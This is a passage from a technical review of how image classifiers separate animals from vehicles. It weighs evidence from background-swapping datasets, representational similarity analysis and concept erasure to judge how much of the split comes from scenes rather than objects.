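The averages put no limit on how many vehicles the network misclassified as animals. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was wrong on 23.7% of pictures with random backgrounds, and vehicles make up only 11.1% of the test set. It could therefore have classified every vehicle as an animal, or none of them, and had the same average, though the first possibility is very unlikely.

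A more dramatic result has the same limitation. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class (the conference version rounds this to 88%). Because they searched for the worst case, this is weak evidence about the effect of a typical background. One insect background made a network classify about half of all non-insect objects as insects, but most of those objects were dogs, birds and other animals.

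A table with four cells would answer the question. Each cell gives the share of pictures that receive any animal label, right or wrong:

| | Background typical of animals | Background typical of vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | $p_{AA}$ | $p_{AV}$ |
| Vehicle | $p_{VA}$ | $p_{VV}$ |

The first letter stands for the object and the second for the background. The effect of the object is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the background is the average difference between the columns:

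$$E_{\text{object}} = \tfrac12\left[(p_{AA}-p_{VA})+(p_{AV}-p_{VV})\right],$$

$$E_{\text{background}} = \tfrac12\left[(p_{AA}-p_{AV})+(p_{VA}-p_{VV})\right].$$

If the strong deflationary reading were true of the labels, the object effect would be about zero. The weak reading requires only a background effect above zero. As an invented example, suppose a network gives animal labels to 98% of animals on grass, 90% of animals on roads, 15% of vehicles on grass and 3% of vehicles on roads. The object effect is then 0.85 and the background effect is 0.10, so the weak reading would be true and the strong one false by a wide margin.

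The ImageNet-9 paper doesn't include this table, but anyone could compute it from the paper's public test pictures. A more evenly mixed set, such as the one in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), would be better. It puts 33 classes on the same set of backgrounds, which includes water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes. The classes include elephants, camels and vultures as well as trucks, locomotives and submarines, so each background is as common for animals as for vehicles.

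### Mismatch by degrees

In ImageNet-9, a background is either right or wrong, but a duck in a hen's farmyard is a milder mismatch than a television. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built ImageNet-OOC1k to measure the difference. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image-completion program, and kept only results that passed visual inspection. They also cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they pasted objects from all these classes into 260 of the backgrounds, making nearly 954,000 pictures, and tested 35 networks on them.

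The first experiments tested objects and backgrounds separately. When the objects were placed on plain black, plain white or random noise, the networks' accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. When shown only the backgrounds, six representative networks were right 13.3% of the time on average, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes, but the objects evidently carried most of the information.

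The wrong answers to empty backgrounds reveal more about coarse category structure, because they are often classes similar to the missing object's. For example, a network shown a farmyard without its hen often predicts another bird. About 25% of the wrong answers fell among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's class, using a similarity measure the researchers derived from trained classifiers. Across all 35 networks, this was 8.9 times the rate they found after shuffling the true classes among the backgrounds.

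This gives a rough idea of how far an empty background could push a network towards the right side. About 40% of ImageNet classes are animals. Suppose that the 25 nearest classes to an animal are all animals too, and that the other wrong answers are random. A background from an animal picture would then produce an animal label with probability

$$0.133 + 0.867\,(0.25 + 0.75\times 0.4) \approx 0.61,$$

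compared with 0.40 for guessing. Both assumptions are crude, and the remaining wrong answers probably aren't random. Some of them name the scene itself, such as "seashore" or "valley", which ImageNet has as classes and which are neither animals nor vehicles. Bersch and colleagues don't sort the answers into animals and vehicles, so the actual share could be well above or below this estimate.

When an object was present, accuracy fell steadily as its class became less similar to that of the object originally on the background. The drop from the most similar to the least similar pairings averaged 14.5 points and ranged from 9 to 19 across networks. All 35 networks showed this drop, including CLIP, so training on captions didn't remove it.

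Individual backgrounds varied much more than these averages suggest. Accuracy fell with distance on 184 of the 260 backgrounds, but on the other 76 it did not fall, and sometimes rose. The backgrounds with the strongest falls were mostly nature scenes, while the exceptions were more often human surroundings such as rooms and roads. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that nature scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, while almost anything can turn up in a house.

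If the explanation is right, the background should impair the prediction more for a car in a meadow than for a cow on a road. The background effect in the four-cell table would then average a large effect and a small one, so the separate cells would be more informative than the average. Backgrounds would also explain one side of the split better than the other, because meadows would push predictions towards "animal" more strongly than streets would push them towards "vehicle".

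### A distance scale made from classifiers

The similarity scale needs some care because it comes from networks much like the ones being tested. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights $u_c$ for each class $c$, and the class score is essentially $u_c\cdot r$, where $r$ is the picture's representation. Bersch and colleagues built the scale by taking the cosine distance between the weight lists of every pair of classes, rescaling the distances and averaging them over ten networks.

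Part of the decline could follow almost automatically from this choice. Suppose a picture's representation is roughly the sum of contributions from the object and the background, $r \approx r_{\text{obj}} + r_{\text{bg}}$. The background then adds $u_c\cdot r_{\text{bg}}$ to the score of the object's class. A farmyard without its hen still produces features that raise the score for "hen", and these features also raise the score for any class whose weights point in a similar direction. Such classes are, by definition, the near ones on the scale, so the farmyard would raise the score for "duck" but not for "television". Real networks don't simply add the two contributions, but this approximation shows why a fall along this scale is less surprising than it seems.

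Eight of the 35 networks had contributed to the scale, so testing them on it risked circularity. Their accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points, compared with 13.3 points for networks from design families that hadn't contributed. For seven of the eight contributors, accuracy fell on average only 0.3 points more on a scale made from the network's own weights than on scales made from the others' weights. The accuracy of the eighth, ResNet-101, fell by 24.3 points on its own scale and 10.9 on the rest, but the other networks' accuracy also fell steeply on ResNet-101's scale.

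They then built new scales from three networks trained on unlabeled images. This still required a last layer trained on the ImageNet labels, so the new scales aren't fully independent. Accuracy fell by 8 to 12 points along them. So the result doesn't depend on testing a network against a scale built from that same network, and classifiers trained in different ways share enough structure that a scale built from one can predict where another's accuracy will fall.

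Bersch and colleagues also ordered the same pairings by distance in WordNet and by how closely example pictures of the two classes resemble each other. On both scales, accuracy fell and then recovered instead of declining steadily, and on the picture-based scale it ended slightly above where it started. Animals and vehicles are far apart in WordNet, so if mismatched meaning were what hurt recognition, their pairings should have been among the worst. The steady decline is better described as reflecting which classes share evidence inside a classifier.

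### Objects that the network finds and then loses

A network may detect an object even when it gives the picture the wrong label. Bersch and colleagues examined ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that combines information from a picture's 196 patches into a summary and predicts the label from that summary. They applied the network's last layer to each patch to see which class the network would predict from that patch.

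In a sample of 75,000 composites, ViT-B/16 gave the right label 57.2% of the time. In another 14.1%, at least 20 patches gave exactly the right class but the final label was wrong. These "found but lost" cases make up about a third of all errors, and the right class usually ranked second in them. The summary and the patches both moved towards the object's class up to the second-to-last block of layers. In the last block, the summary moved back away from it while the patches kept moving towards it.

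Bersch and colleagues corrected some of these errors with a rule that swaps the first and second answers when their scores are close, the classes are dissimilar, and the patches supporting the second answer form the tighter cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost pictures and made 456 correct ones wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, although they chose the thresholds on the same pictures. The unchanged rule raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers.

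For the animal–vehicle split, a network's label can understate how much information it has about the object. A car in a meadow might be labelled an animal even though many patches are classified as "car". But most of the fall in accuracy with distance came from errors in which few or no patches were classified correctly. In those cases, the mismatched background seems to have prevented recognition, or the object was hard to recognise anyway.

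A patch's position also doesn't reliably show what its numbers describe. In the clearest successes, the objects covered only about a tenth of the picture on average, but about 142 of the 196 patches ended up predicting the object's class, including many patches of background.

Information from the background spreads too. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced it by running a network on two versions of a picture, one with a visual cue, such as a water background, and one without. At a chosen layer $l$, they replaced the numbers at the cue's location in the first run with those from the second, and let the network finish. If $z$ is the original score for the predicted class, $z_{\text{removed}}$ the score when the cue is absent from the picture, and $z_l$ the score after the replacement, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes is

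$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_{\text{removed}}}.$$

$W_l$ is close to 1 in early layers, where replacing the numbers at the cue's location works about as well as editing the picture. In 80–89% of cases, the difference between the two runs spread beyond that location before $W_l$ collapsed, as measured by how much of the difference remained there. The collapse typically came 57–66% of the way through the network, and from then on replacing the background's own patches no longer removed the background's influence.

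The paper removes cues at one location inside the network, after earlier layers have already processed the meadow. Its subtitle, which says that classifiers keep using cues after the cues are removed, therefore doesn't mean that a network responds to a meadow that is no longer in the picture. A cut-and-paste test changes the pixels before any layer processes them, so the original meadow can't affect the prediction. But an analyst who takes only the patches covering the cow in a late layer can't assume they are free of background, because earlier layers have already processed it.

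Wang and Lu kept only pictures in which removing the cue lowered the predicted class's score enough to matter, so their percentages don't show how often models rely on the background. Each of their main tests also covers only animals or only vehicles, using one collection of birds and another of cars.

### Unusual backgrounds in real photographs

Natural photographs of animals in unusual places vary the background without cutting and pasting. In 2024, Wang and colleagues (a different group) released CounterAnimal, which shows 45 kinds of animal in both common and uncommon surroundings. *SwordBench* (2026) gives the example of polar bears on grass instead of snow. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) contrasts these unedited photographs with its own synthetic training pictures.

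CLIP had already done worse on birds pasted onto mismatched backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water but only 70.1% over land, while its accuracy on landbirds fell from 99.1% over land to 90.5% over water. CounterAnimal seemed to confirm this weakness with unedited photos, since CLIP models did markedly worse on the half with uncommon backgrounds.

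Rubinstein and colleagues tested whether the background caused the difference between the two halves, which was 15.0 points for a large CLIP model. They used a segmentation program to isolate the animal, replaced everything else with grey and enlarged the crop. The difference fell to 8.5 points, but it should have disappeared if the background had caused all of it. They conclude that the uncommon photographs are also harder for other reasons.

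The best method picked whichever of the program's cut-outs scored highest for the correct label, which no real classifier could do. That doesn't seem to matter here, because a method without access to the label left a similar difference of 8.8 points. Cropping is a bigger complication because it makes small animals larger. If the uncommon photographs tend to show animals from farther away, some of the 6.5 points that disappeared were due to size. Imperfect cut-outs also keep a fringe of grass or snow, so some of the remaining 8.5 points could still be due to background. The experiment is good evidence that surroundings don't account for all 15 points, but it can't show exactly how many they do account for.

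CounterAnimal contains no vehicles, and its difference in accuracy concerns only which animal the model chooses. If CLIP called a polar bear on grass a brown bear, the answer would count as an error even though CLIP had still classified the bear as an animal. With a matching set of unedited vehicle photographs, such as boats in gardens and cars in woods, researchers could fill in the four-cell table without pasting objects onto new backgrounds.

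*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* uses CounterAnimal for a harsher test. It trains a classifier to distinguish two similar animals, each shown in only one kind of surroundings, and then tests it mainly on pictures of each animal in the other's surroundings. A classifier that learned the surroundings will get those pictures wrong. The same test could be run on animals and vehicles, with horses shown only in fields and lorries only on roads during training. It would measure how readily a new classifier built on a model's existing features relies on the scene when object and scene predict the answer equally well.

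### Pasting artefacts

Pasting an object into a new scene can reduce accuracy more than a wrong background does. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.2% on unedited photographs to 82.3% when Xiao and colleagues pasted the object onto another background from its own class. This loss of 13.9 points is more than twice the background gap of 6.0 points. The cut-outs can have rough edges and traces of their old surroundings, and their lighting or viewing angle may not suit the new scene.

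Xiao and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network "required" the background for about 35% of its test pictures, meaning that it was right on the full photograph and wrong after they changed the background. The network's accuracy was 86% on unedited photographs, 74% when objects were pasted onto suitable backgrounds, and 54% when they were pasted onto random ones. Since 12 of the 32 points were lost even with a suitable background, a good part of the 35% may reflect the pasting.

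Artefacts would be a particular problem for the animal–vehicle table if they differed between the two categories. Fur and thin legs are probably harder to cut out cleanly than the side of a lorry, and a cow with a missing leg looks less like a cow. Comparing the same cow cut-outs on meadows and on roads removes most of this problem, but it remains when comparing pasted cows with pasted lorries.

Removing the object from a picture leaves other clues to its class. A black rectangle in its place shows how large the object was, and size is related to class. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects without backgrounds and then tested it on backgrounds without objects, it scored about 23%, twice the rate for guessing. A black cutout in the exact shape of the object reveals much more. Networks trained and tested on pictures with such cutouts reached 71%, against 54% with rectangles.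 An outline is information about the object, so the 71% shouldn't count as accuracy from the background.

A learned image-completion program can fill the hole realistically, but it may have picked up the associations under study and might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. To avoid this, Xiao and colleagues copied in strips of the surrounding background. Bersch and colleagues used a learned program, but selected the area by hand and repeated the filling where needed.

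ImageNet-OOC1k has the most thorough checks on pasting so far. The size, position and shape of the cut-outs hardly varied with the distance between object and background, so they can't explain why accuracy fell. Adjusting for position, size and the average difficulty of each background and cut-out reduced the fall from 14.5 to 9.9 points. In a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, adjusting for jumps in brightness and colour at the object's edge made almost no difference. These checks can't measure whether a particular object suits a particular scene in its lighting or perspective.

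Another approach leaves the object and background in place and adds random noise to one of them. Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, found that networks were on average more sensitive to noise on the object, but that for some pictures, highly accurate networks were much more sensitive to noise on the background. This method leaves no pasted edge, and the average result is consistent with the ImageNet-OOC1k finding that the object usually matters more. However, a noisy background isn't evidence for the wrong class, so the method can't show what happens when the background suggests a different class from the object, as when a cow stands on a road.

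### Colour or place

Replacing a meadow with a road changes the background's statistics, by removing green and fine texture, and its content, because the scene is no longer a meadow. The background gap therefore combines these two of the four possible sources of the split.

Xiao and colleagues also blurred the background instead of replacing it. Networks did better than with a black background, but not as well as with a sharp one from the right class. This suggests that colour and rough layout, which survive blurring, are of some use. But a blurred beach is often still recognisable as a beach, so the networks may have been using the type of scene as well.

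Bersch and colleagues found that objects in ImageNet-OOC1k were about as hard to recognise on noise with the spectrum typical of photographs as on solid black or white. So a natural background must help through something more specific than a natural-looking spectrum, such as the green of a field or the field itself. Answers like "seashore" show that the networks can name some places, although a pale band below a blue one might be enough for that.

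To separate the two, a researcher could paste the same cow onto a road, a phase-scrambled road and a road tinted green. If the scrambled road reduced animal labels as much as the real one, its spectrum and colour would be enough to explain the effect. If only the real road reduced them, the cause could be its layout or the model recognising it as a road. The tinted road would test colour alone.

ImageNet-OOC1k allows a comparison without scrambling. Its backgrounds include 64 fields, 50 snow scenes, and many rooms and walls. Camels don't normally appear in snow, so an association between the two can't help the network. If the network gave animal labels to camels and other animals not normally found in snow as often on snow as on green fields, but less often against white walls, the outdoor setting would matter more than its colour.

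## Separating object from scene inside the network

A researcher has to measure distances between the network's representations to find out how much of the separation between animals and vehicles comes from their backgrounds. Accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds isn't enough, because moving a cow from grass to a road might shift its representation a long way towards the cars without changing the predicted label.

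### Four pictures, six distances

The simplest design crosses two objects with two backgrounds. The distances in this example are invented.

| Pair of pictures | What differs | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, cow on road | Background | 0.3 |
| Car on grass, car on road | Background | 0.3 |
| Cow on grass, car on grass | Object | 0.5 |
| Cow on road, car on road | Object | 0.5 |
| Cow on grass, car on road | Both | 0.8 |
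| Cow on road, car on grass | Both | 0.8 |

Ordinary photographs mostly show cows on grass and cars on roads, so comparing them gives only the combined difference of 0.8. Of that, 0.5 comes from category and 0.3 from background. Attributing the whole difference to background would therefore be a larger error than attributing it all to category.

The parts add up neatly here because the example makes them do so. Suppose the distance is the square of the straight-line distance. Let $a$ be the shift in the representation when a cow replaces a car, and $b$ the shift when grass replaces a road. If the shifts simply add, the distance between the cow on grass and the car on the road is

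$$\lVert a+b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,a\cdot b,$$

and the distance between the cow on the road and the car on grass is the same except for a minus sign before the last term. The two are equal only if the shifts are at right angles. If grass moves a picture partly in the same direction as a cow does, the usual pairing lies farther apart than the unusual one, perhaps at 1.0 against 0.6. The extra 0.2 in the usual pairing then belongs to the object and the background jointly, and there is no single correct way to divide the 1.0 between them.

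The six distances also show whether the shifts add at all. The four distances with one change, minus the two with both, come to

$$\lVert x_{\text{cow, grass}}-x_{\text{cow, road}}-x_{\text{car, grass}}+x_{\text{car, road}}\rVert^2.$$

This is zero, as in the table, if a new background has the same effect on a cow as on a car. A large value would mean that the background's effect depends on the object.

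Comparing one cow with one car can't separate a category difference from the ordinary difference between two objects, though. If a cow and a horse on the same grass were 0.4 apart, only 0.1 of the 0.5 between cow and car would count towards the split. An experiment needs many animals and many vehicles, each on every background. Even then, the object's share includes both object statistics and object content.

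### Polar bears and ice

Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023), in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, put animals and scenes in separate pictures and tested whether networks and brains represent each animal as similar to the place where it lives. They used 48 pictures, four of each animal and four of each scene, in six pairs: clownfish and anemones, ladybirds and leaves, perching birds and branches, seagulls and seashores, polar bears and ice, and gorillas and jungle. The animals appeared against neutral backgrounds, so the polar bear pictures contained no ice. The researchers also matched the animals for body shape. A polar bear is built rather like a gorilla, so body shape would not explain why a network placed it nearer to ice than to jungle.

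They then expressed four hypotheses as dissimilarity matrices. In the domain model, animals resemble animals and scenes resemble scenes. In the co-occurrence model, each animal resembles its own scene. The condition model groups only the four pictures of the same animal or scene, and the last model uses GIST, the layout descriptor. The domain and co-occurrence models were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so a system could fit one without fitting the other.

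The researchers compared these models with each layer of four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, a VGG network, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) and with brain scans of 19 people. In the scanner, the participants rated how often each picture would occur together with the previous one. The table gives the main brain results as correlations on Fisher's scale, $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, after correction for the other models. A score of 0.84 is an ordinary correlation of 0.69, and small values are nearly the same on both scales.

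| Brain region | Models that fit |
|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | GIST (0.14) |
| Areas that prefer animals | Domain (over 0.84) |
| Areas that prefer scenes (two of the three) | Domain (0.29 and 0.46) |
| Intraparietal sulcus | Co-occurrence (0.18) and domain (0.18) |
| Dorsal prefrontal cortex | Co-occurrence (0.16) |

The networks followed a similar sequence. GIST fitted the early layers best, the domain model the middle and fairly late layers, and the co-occurrence model the final ones. The final layers therefore represented a polar bear on a plain grey background similarly to pictures of ice with no bear in them.

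The participants also sorted the 48 pictures by how often they see the pictured things together, and their sorting agreed with this arrangement. Its match with the networks rose through the layers and peaked near the end, at 0.46 for AlexNet, 0.56 for ResNet-50, 0.59 for the VGG network and 0.65 for GoogLeNet. Although the networks were trained only to name objects, they had also learned a fair amount of what people know about where animals live.

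The brain and the networks link animals to their scenes in different places. Human visual cortex represented animals and scenes separately, and the association appeared only in the frontal and parietal regions, which support goal-directed behaviour. In the networks, it appeared in the same final layers that represent the object. In the later version of their paper, Bracci and colleagues describe object and scene information in those layers as more entangled than in human visual cortex. Their preprint, *Object-scene conceptual regularities reveal fundamental differences between biological and artificial object vision* (Bracci, Mraz and colleagues, 2021), attributed a single entangled representation to neural networks in general. The later claim is better supported, because the middle layers do separate animals from scenes.

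The comparison is also a little unfair to the networks. The function of a classifier's last layers is to produce a label, which no area of visual cortex does, and ice in a picture is good evidence for "polar bear" among ImageNet's classes. The participants were also judging co-occurrence in the scanner, which could have strengthened the association in the frontal and parietal regions.

Bracci and colleagues also found that, in the brain, areas that prefer animals ordered them from mammals through birds to fish and insects, while areas that prefer scenes distinguished open landscapes from close-ups such as leaves. GoogLeNet showed the animal ordering in some layers when trained on objects, but it lacked the scene distinction even when trained on scenes. The animal ordering could reflect learned degrees of animacy, but it could also reflect body shape, because the matched animals fall into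 the same three steps.

### Changing what the network learns from

The networks could have associated animals with scenes because the two look alike, as polar bears and ice do in both being white. Bracci and colleagues therefore trained new copies of AlexNet on artificial pictures in which they controlled the pairing. They pasted six kinds of object (buses, clocks, dogs, giraffes, televisions and umbrellas) onto six kinds of scene, such as glaciers, deserts and church interiors. They varied how consistent the pairing was, from every scene being equally likely behind every object to each kind of object always having the same kind of scene. They trained five networks at each level of consistency and tested them on objects against neutral backgrounds and on scenes without objects.

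The co-occurrence score in a late layer was 0.01 with random pairing and rose to 0.20, 0.27 and 0.32 as the pairing became more regular. The pairings were arbitrary, so natural resemblance can't explain the increase. The condition model's score, which measures grouping by kind of object or scene, fell from 0.17 under random pairing to below 0.06 at all the other levels. These were small networks trained on 10,500 pictures, and Bracci and colleagues present them only as a proof of principle.

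This result complicates the scheme of four sources, which concerns the information in the test picture. A picture of a lone polar bear has almost no background, so the network must be using the bear itself when it places the picture near ice. But it learned that association from backgrounds in its training pictures. Cows and horses could likewise be close to each other because both appeared in meadows during training, and cars and trucks because both appeared on streets. The animal–vehicle split would then survive a plain background, and even a cow on a road might stay with the animals, although training scenes had shaped the grouping.

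Bracci and colleagues raise the possibility that networks separate animals from inanimate objects because animals typically appear in particular surroundings. They don't test it, and their main pictures include no vehicles. A researcher could test it by adapting the training experiment, with one network trained on animals and vehicles in their usual places and another on the same objects with random backgrounds, and then measuring the distances between cut-out objects in both. If cut-out horses lay close to cut-out frogs only in the first network, that closeness would come from the scenes in its training pictures. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on random backgrounds to measure their accuracy, and similar networks would work for this test.

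### Correcting for scenes by calculation

Showing each object against each background is impractical for a map of thousands of ordinary photographs. Researchers can instead measure how similar the scenes are and correct for that similarity. They could apply this correction, for instance, to the loss kernel, a matrix that Adam and colleagues computed for ImageNet.

The usual tool is the partial correlation. Let $M$ be the network's similarities, $C$ a matrix that records whether two pictures belong to the same broad category, and $S$ a measure of scene similarity. The correlation between network and category after correction for scenes is

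$$r_{MC\cdot S}=\frac{r_{MC}-r_{MS}\,r_{CS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MS}^2)(1-r_{CS}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the network correlates with category at 0.50 and with scenes at 0.45, and category correlates with scenes at 0.60 (all invented). If scenes alone linked the network to category, the first correlation should be only $0.45\times0.60=0.27$. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.50-0.27}{\sqrt{(1-0.2025)(1-0.36)}}\approx 0.32.$$

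Scenes therefore account for much of the agreement, but not all of it. Every picture appears in many pairs, so the entries of a matrix aren't independent. To account for this in their significance test, Bracci and colleagues shuffled the picture labels 10,000 times and recomputed the scores.

The 0.32 is only as good as the measure of scenes. Imagine a network that uses scenes and nothing else. It correlates at 0.80 with true scene similarity, which correlates at 0.60 with category, so the network correlates with category at 0.48. The researcher doesn't have true scene similarity, only a rough measure such as mean colour that correlates with it at 0.70. If the measure's errors are unrelated to everything else, it will correlate with the network at 0.56 and with category at 0.42, and the partial correlation will be

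$$\frac{0.48-0.56\times0.42}{\sqrt{(1-0.3136)(1-0.1764)}}\approx 0.33.$$

That is almost the same as the previous result, from a network with no information about objects. A correlation that remains after controlling for scene is weak evidence of object information unless the scene measure is very good.

The opposite mistake occurs when the measure of scene similarity also includes the objects. Suppose the researcher measures scene similarity with a second trained network, which recognises cows as well as meadows. Its similarities might correlate at 0.70 with both the first network's similarities and category. If the first network's similarities correlate with category at 0.50, the partial correlation is $(0.50-0.49)/(1-0.49)$, or about 0.02. The split seems to disappear, but the correction may have removed the effect of the animals along with that of their surroundings. Cutting the objects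 out of the images before measuring the scenes reduces the problem, as long as the holes don't keep the objects' outlines.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) applies a similar correction when comparing two networks. It uses regression to remove the part of the similarity between images in each network that can be predicted from the similarity of the input images. The corrected scores agreed better with how similar the networks' training domains were. The method assumes that the effect of input similarity is additive, which may not hold in deeper layers, and it helped more in shallow ones. The animal–vehicle question is most interesting in deep layers, so a correction based on raw pixels is probably too weak for it.

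### Saliency and captions

*Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced* (Opiełka, Loke and Scholte, 2024) compared networks with a low-level measure and a measure of meaning. The low-level measure was a saliency map, which marks the places in a picture that differ from their immediate surroundings in colour, orientation or brightness. The measure of meaning came from captions that five people had written for each picture. A language model turned each caption into 512 numbers, and the researchers averaged these across the picture's five captions.

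Researchers built dissimilarity matrices from captions and from saliency for 1,150 photographs and correlated them with the layers of ResNets (a family of convolutional networks) and vision transformers. Some networks had learned ImageNet's labels, and others had learned to match pictures with captions, as CLIP models do. Correlation with the caption matrix generally increased with depth, although in some transformers it peaked before the final layer. CLIP training raised it further. Correlation with the saliency matrix was negative in some early layers of the ResNets, especially the CLIP-trained ones, and the researchers interpret this as active suppression of salient information.

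They also pasted a second picture, a tenth of the photograph's area, near the edge of each photograph. Some of these pictures stood out visually, and others were unrelated in meaning to the photograph. The unrelated pictures generally reduced classification accuracy more. With them, the share of photographs for which a CLIP transformer had a correct label among its top five fell by 5.7 percentage points from 43.7%. Pictures that stood out but had a related meaning reduced that share by only 0.5 points.

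Late layers could produce these results without representing what objects are. A caption such as "a cow in a field" describes both the object and its surroundings, so a network that recognised only fields would also match the captions to some extent. Low saliency scores don't rule out simple cues either. A saliency map records where something stands out but not what it looks like, so a brown cow in the middle of a meadow and a red car in the middle of a road could have nearly the same map. A network could therefore ignore saliency and still sort pictures by how green they are.

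### A single pixel can produce the same geometry

Two systems with matching dissimilarity matrices may still respond to quite different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* with networks that classify pictures by a single pixel.

They first trained a VGG-16 network normally on CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between the ten classes inside the network. Then they added one pixel to every training picture, at a position that depended on the picture's class. Classes that were close together in the first network got pixels at nearby positions. A second network trained on these pictures learned to use only the pixel. It classified pictures perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance without it.

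On pictures with the pixel, the two networks' RSA score was almost as high as that of two ordinarily trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions didn't follow the ordinary network's distances or when the test pictures had no pixel. The two sets of distances did agree in the high-scoring case, but one came from photographs of animals and vehicles and the other from the position of the pixel.

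The researchers had arranged the match between the cue and a network's distances, and a real cue might not line up so well. Their last experiment didn't need this fine tuning. They used a well-known set of pictures of animate things (human and animal faces and bodies) and inanimate ones, and placed the pixels according to this hierarchy alone. In one arrangement, pixels for inanimate classes were near the top of the picture and those for animate classes were near the bottom. A network that relied on these pixels matched responses in human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. The match was clearly lower when the pixel positions were random.

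Backgrounds could easily have this kind of hierarchy. Meadows look more like woods than like motorways or car parks, which also resemble each other. A network that used only backgrounds could therefore reproduce much of the layout of a network that used only objects, with animals on one side and vehicles on the other. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show this happening in existing datasets. They consider RSA useful for comparing a system's matrix with matrices built from clear hypotheses, as Bracci and colleagues did, but object to inferring a shared mechanism when both matrices come from complex systems.

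They also doubt that statistical correction is enough, because researchers can correct only for cues they have thought to measure. A workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, calls for experiments that alter the pictures to remove the confounds. The crossed design does this for the background in the animal–vehicle split.

### Erasing the background from the representation

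Another approach edits the representation itself. If a researcher could remove only the information about the background, any remaining split would come from the objects. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, describes a precise way to do part of this.

The method needs a set of representations with a label for the property to remove, such as grass or road. The paper proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at the label exactly when the groups have the same average representation. It then finds the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that makes the averages equal:

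$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average representation over all the pictures. $W$ rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the part in which the grass and road averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two kinds of background, the edit removes a single direction.

The paper's experiments all use language models, so they don't test the animal–vehicle split, but they show why the procedure needs controls. Erasing information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, apparently because it damaged other information too. Someone who used only the cruder method would have overestimated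 how much the model depends on parts of speech.

Ordinary photographs cause a further problem, because background and category go together. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of animals and vehicles, with 90% of the animals on grass and 90% of the vehicles on roads. With $a$ and $b$ as the shifts due to object and background, the averages for grass and road differ by $b+0.8a$, since grass pictures are also mostly animal pictures. Let $E$ be the linear part of the edit. Making the averages equal means that

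$$E(b+0.8a)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Eb=-0.8\,Ea.$$

The gap between the average animal and the average vehicle was $a+0.8b$ before the edit and is $E(a+0.8b) = 0.36\,Ea$ after it. The edit has removed much of the object's contribution along with the background's. It also hasn't fully removed the background, because $Eb$ is zero only if $Ea$ is, so a classifier could still tell grass from road among the animals alone.

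*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws the same distinction between erasing a property over a whole dataset, as LEACE does, and erasing it within each group of a task. It also discusses SPLINCE, an eraser that preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. SPLINCE would be a bad choice here because, with animal or vehicle as the task label, it would preserve the split by design, and the split's survival would not be evidence either way.

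A better plan is to calculate the edit from crossed pictures, in which every object appears equally often on grass and on road. The averages for the two backgrounds then differ by $b$ alone. The edit removes $b$, and the gap between animals and vehicles becomes $Ea$. The researcher can apply the same edit to ordinary photographs and check whether the two groups still separate.

The split could disappear because the strong deflationary reading is right, which is the obvious explanation, or because cows and grass push the representation in the same direction, so that erasing one also erases the other. The crossed pictures can distinguish these explanations, because they show whether the representations of a cow and a car on the same background are far apart before the edit. If the split only shrank, either the surroundings contributed to it or the two directions partly overlap.

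If the split survived the edit almost intact, the difference between grass and road could not be its main source. But the label "grass or road" is crude, and an edit based on it would leave in place any difference between a pasture and a lawn. The edit also removes only what a linear classifier can use, so a later layer could still recover the background from a nonlinear pattern. This is why the *LEACE* experiments on LLaMA erased parts of speech from every layer in turn.

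Erasure can also test what the network uses, if the researcher passes the edited representation through the remaining layers and checks whether the predicted labels change. The best layer for this test may not be the one where the background is easiest to decode. In the language model BERT, simple classifiers decoded parts of speech best from fairly early layers, but erasing part-of-speech information hurt performance most in layer 11 of 12.

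## Objects shown without scenes

Removing the background from a picture is easier than erasing it from a model's representation. If animals and vehicles still separate on blank backgrounds, the background of the test picture can't be the whole cause of the split. Bersch and colleagues' networks could still recognise many objects against plain colours or noise, but that test covered individual classes rather than the animal–vehicle split.

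Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, looked directly for a split, but between animals and all inanimate objects rather than just vehicles. They gave AlexNet 120 colour pictures of animals and 120 of objects, all on isolated backgrounds, and took the 4,096 numbers that the network computes for each picture just before its class scores. They displayed this layer using a self-organising map, a 20-by-20 grid of units, each with its own list of 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts the lists until neighbouring units have similar ones and the grid as a whole covers the range of ordinary photographs. A unit responds strongly to a picture when the picture's numbers, treated as a vector, point in a similar direction to the unit's list.

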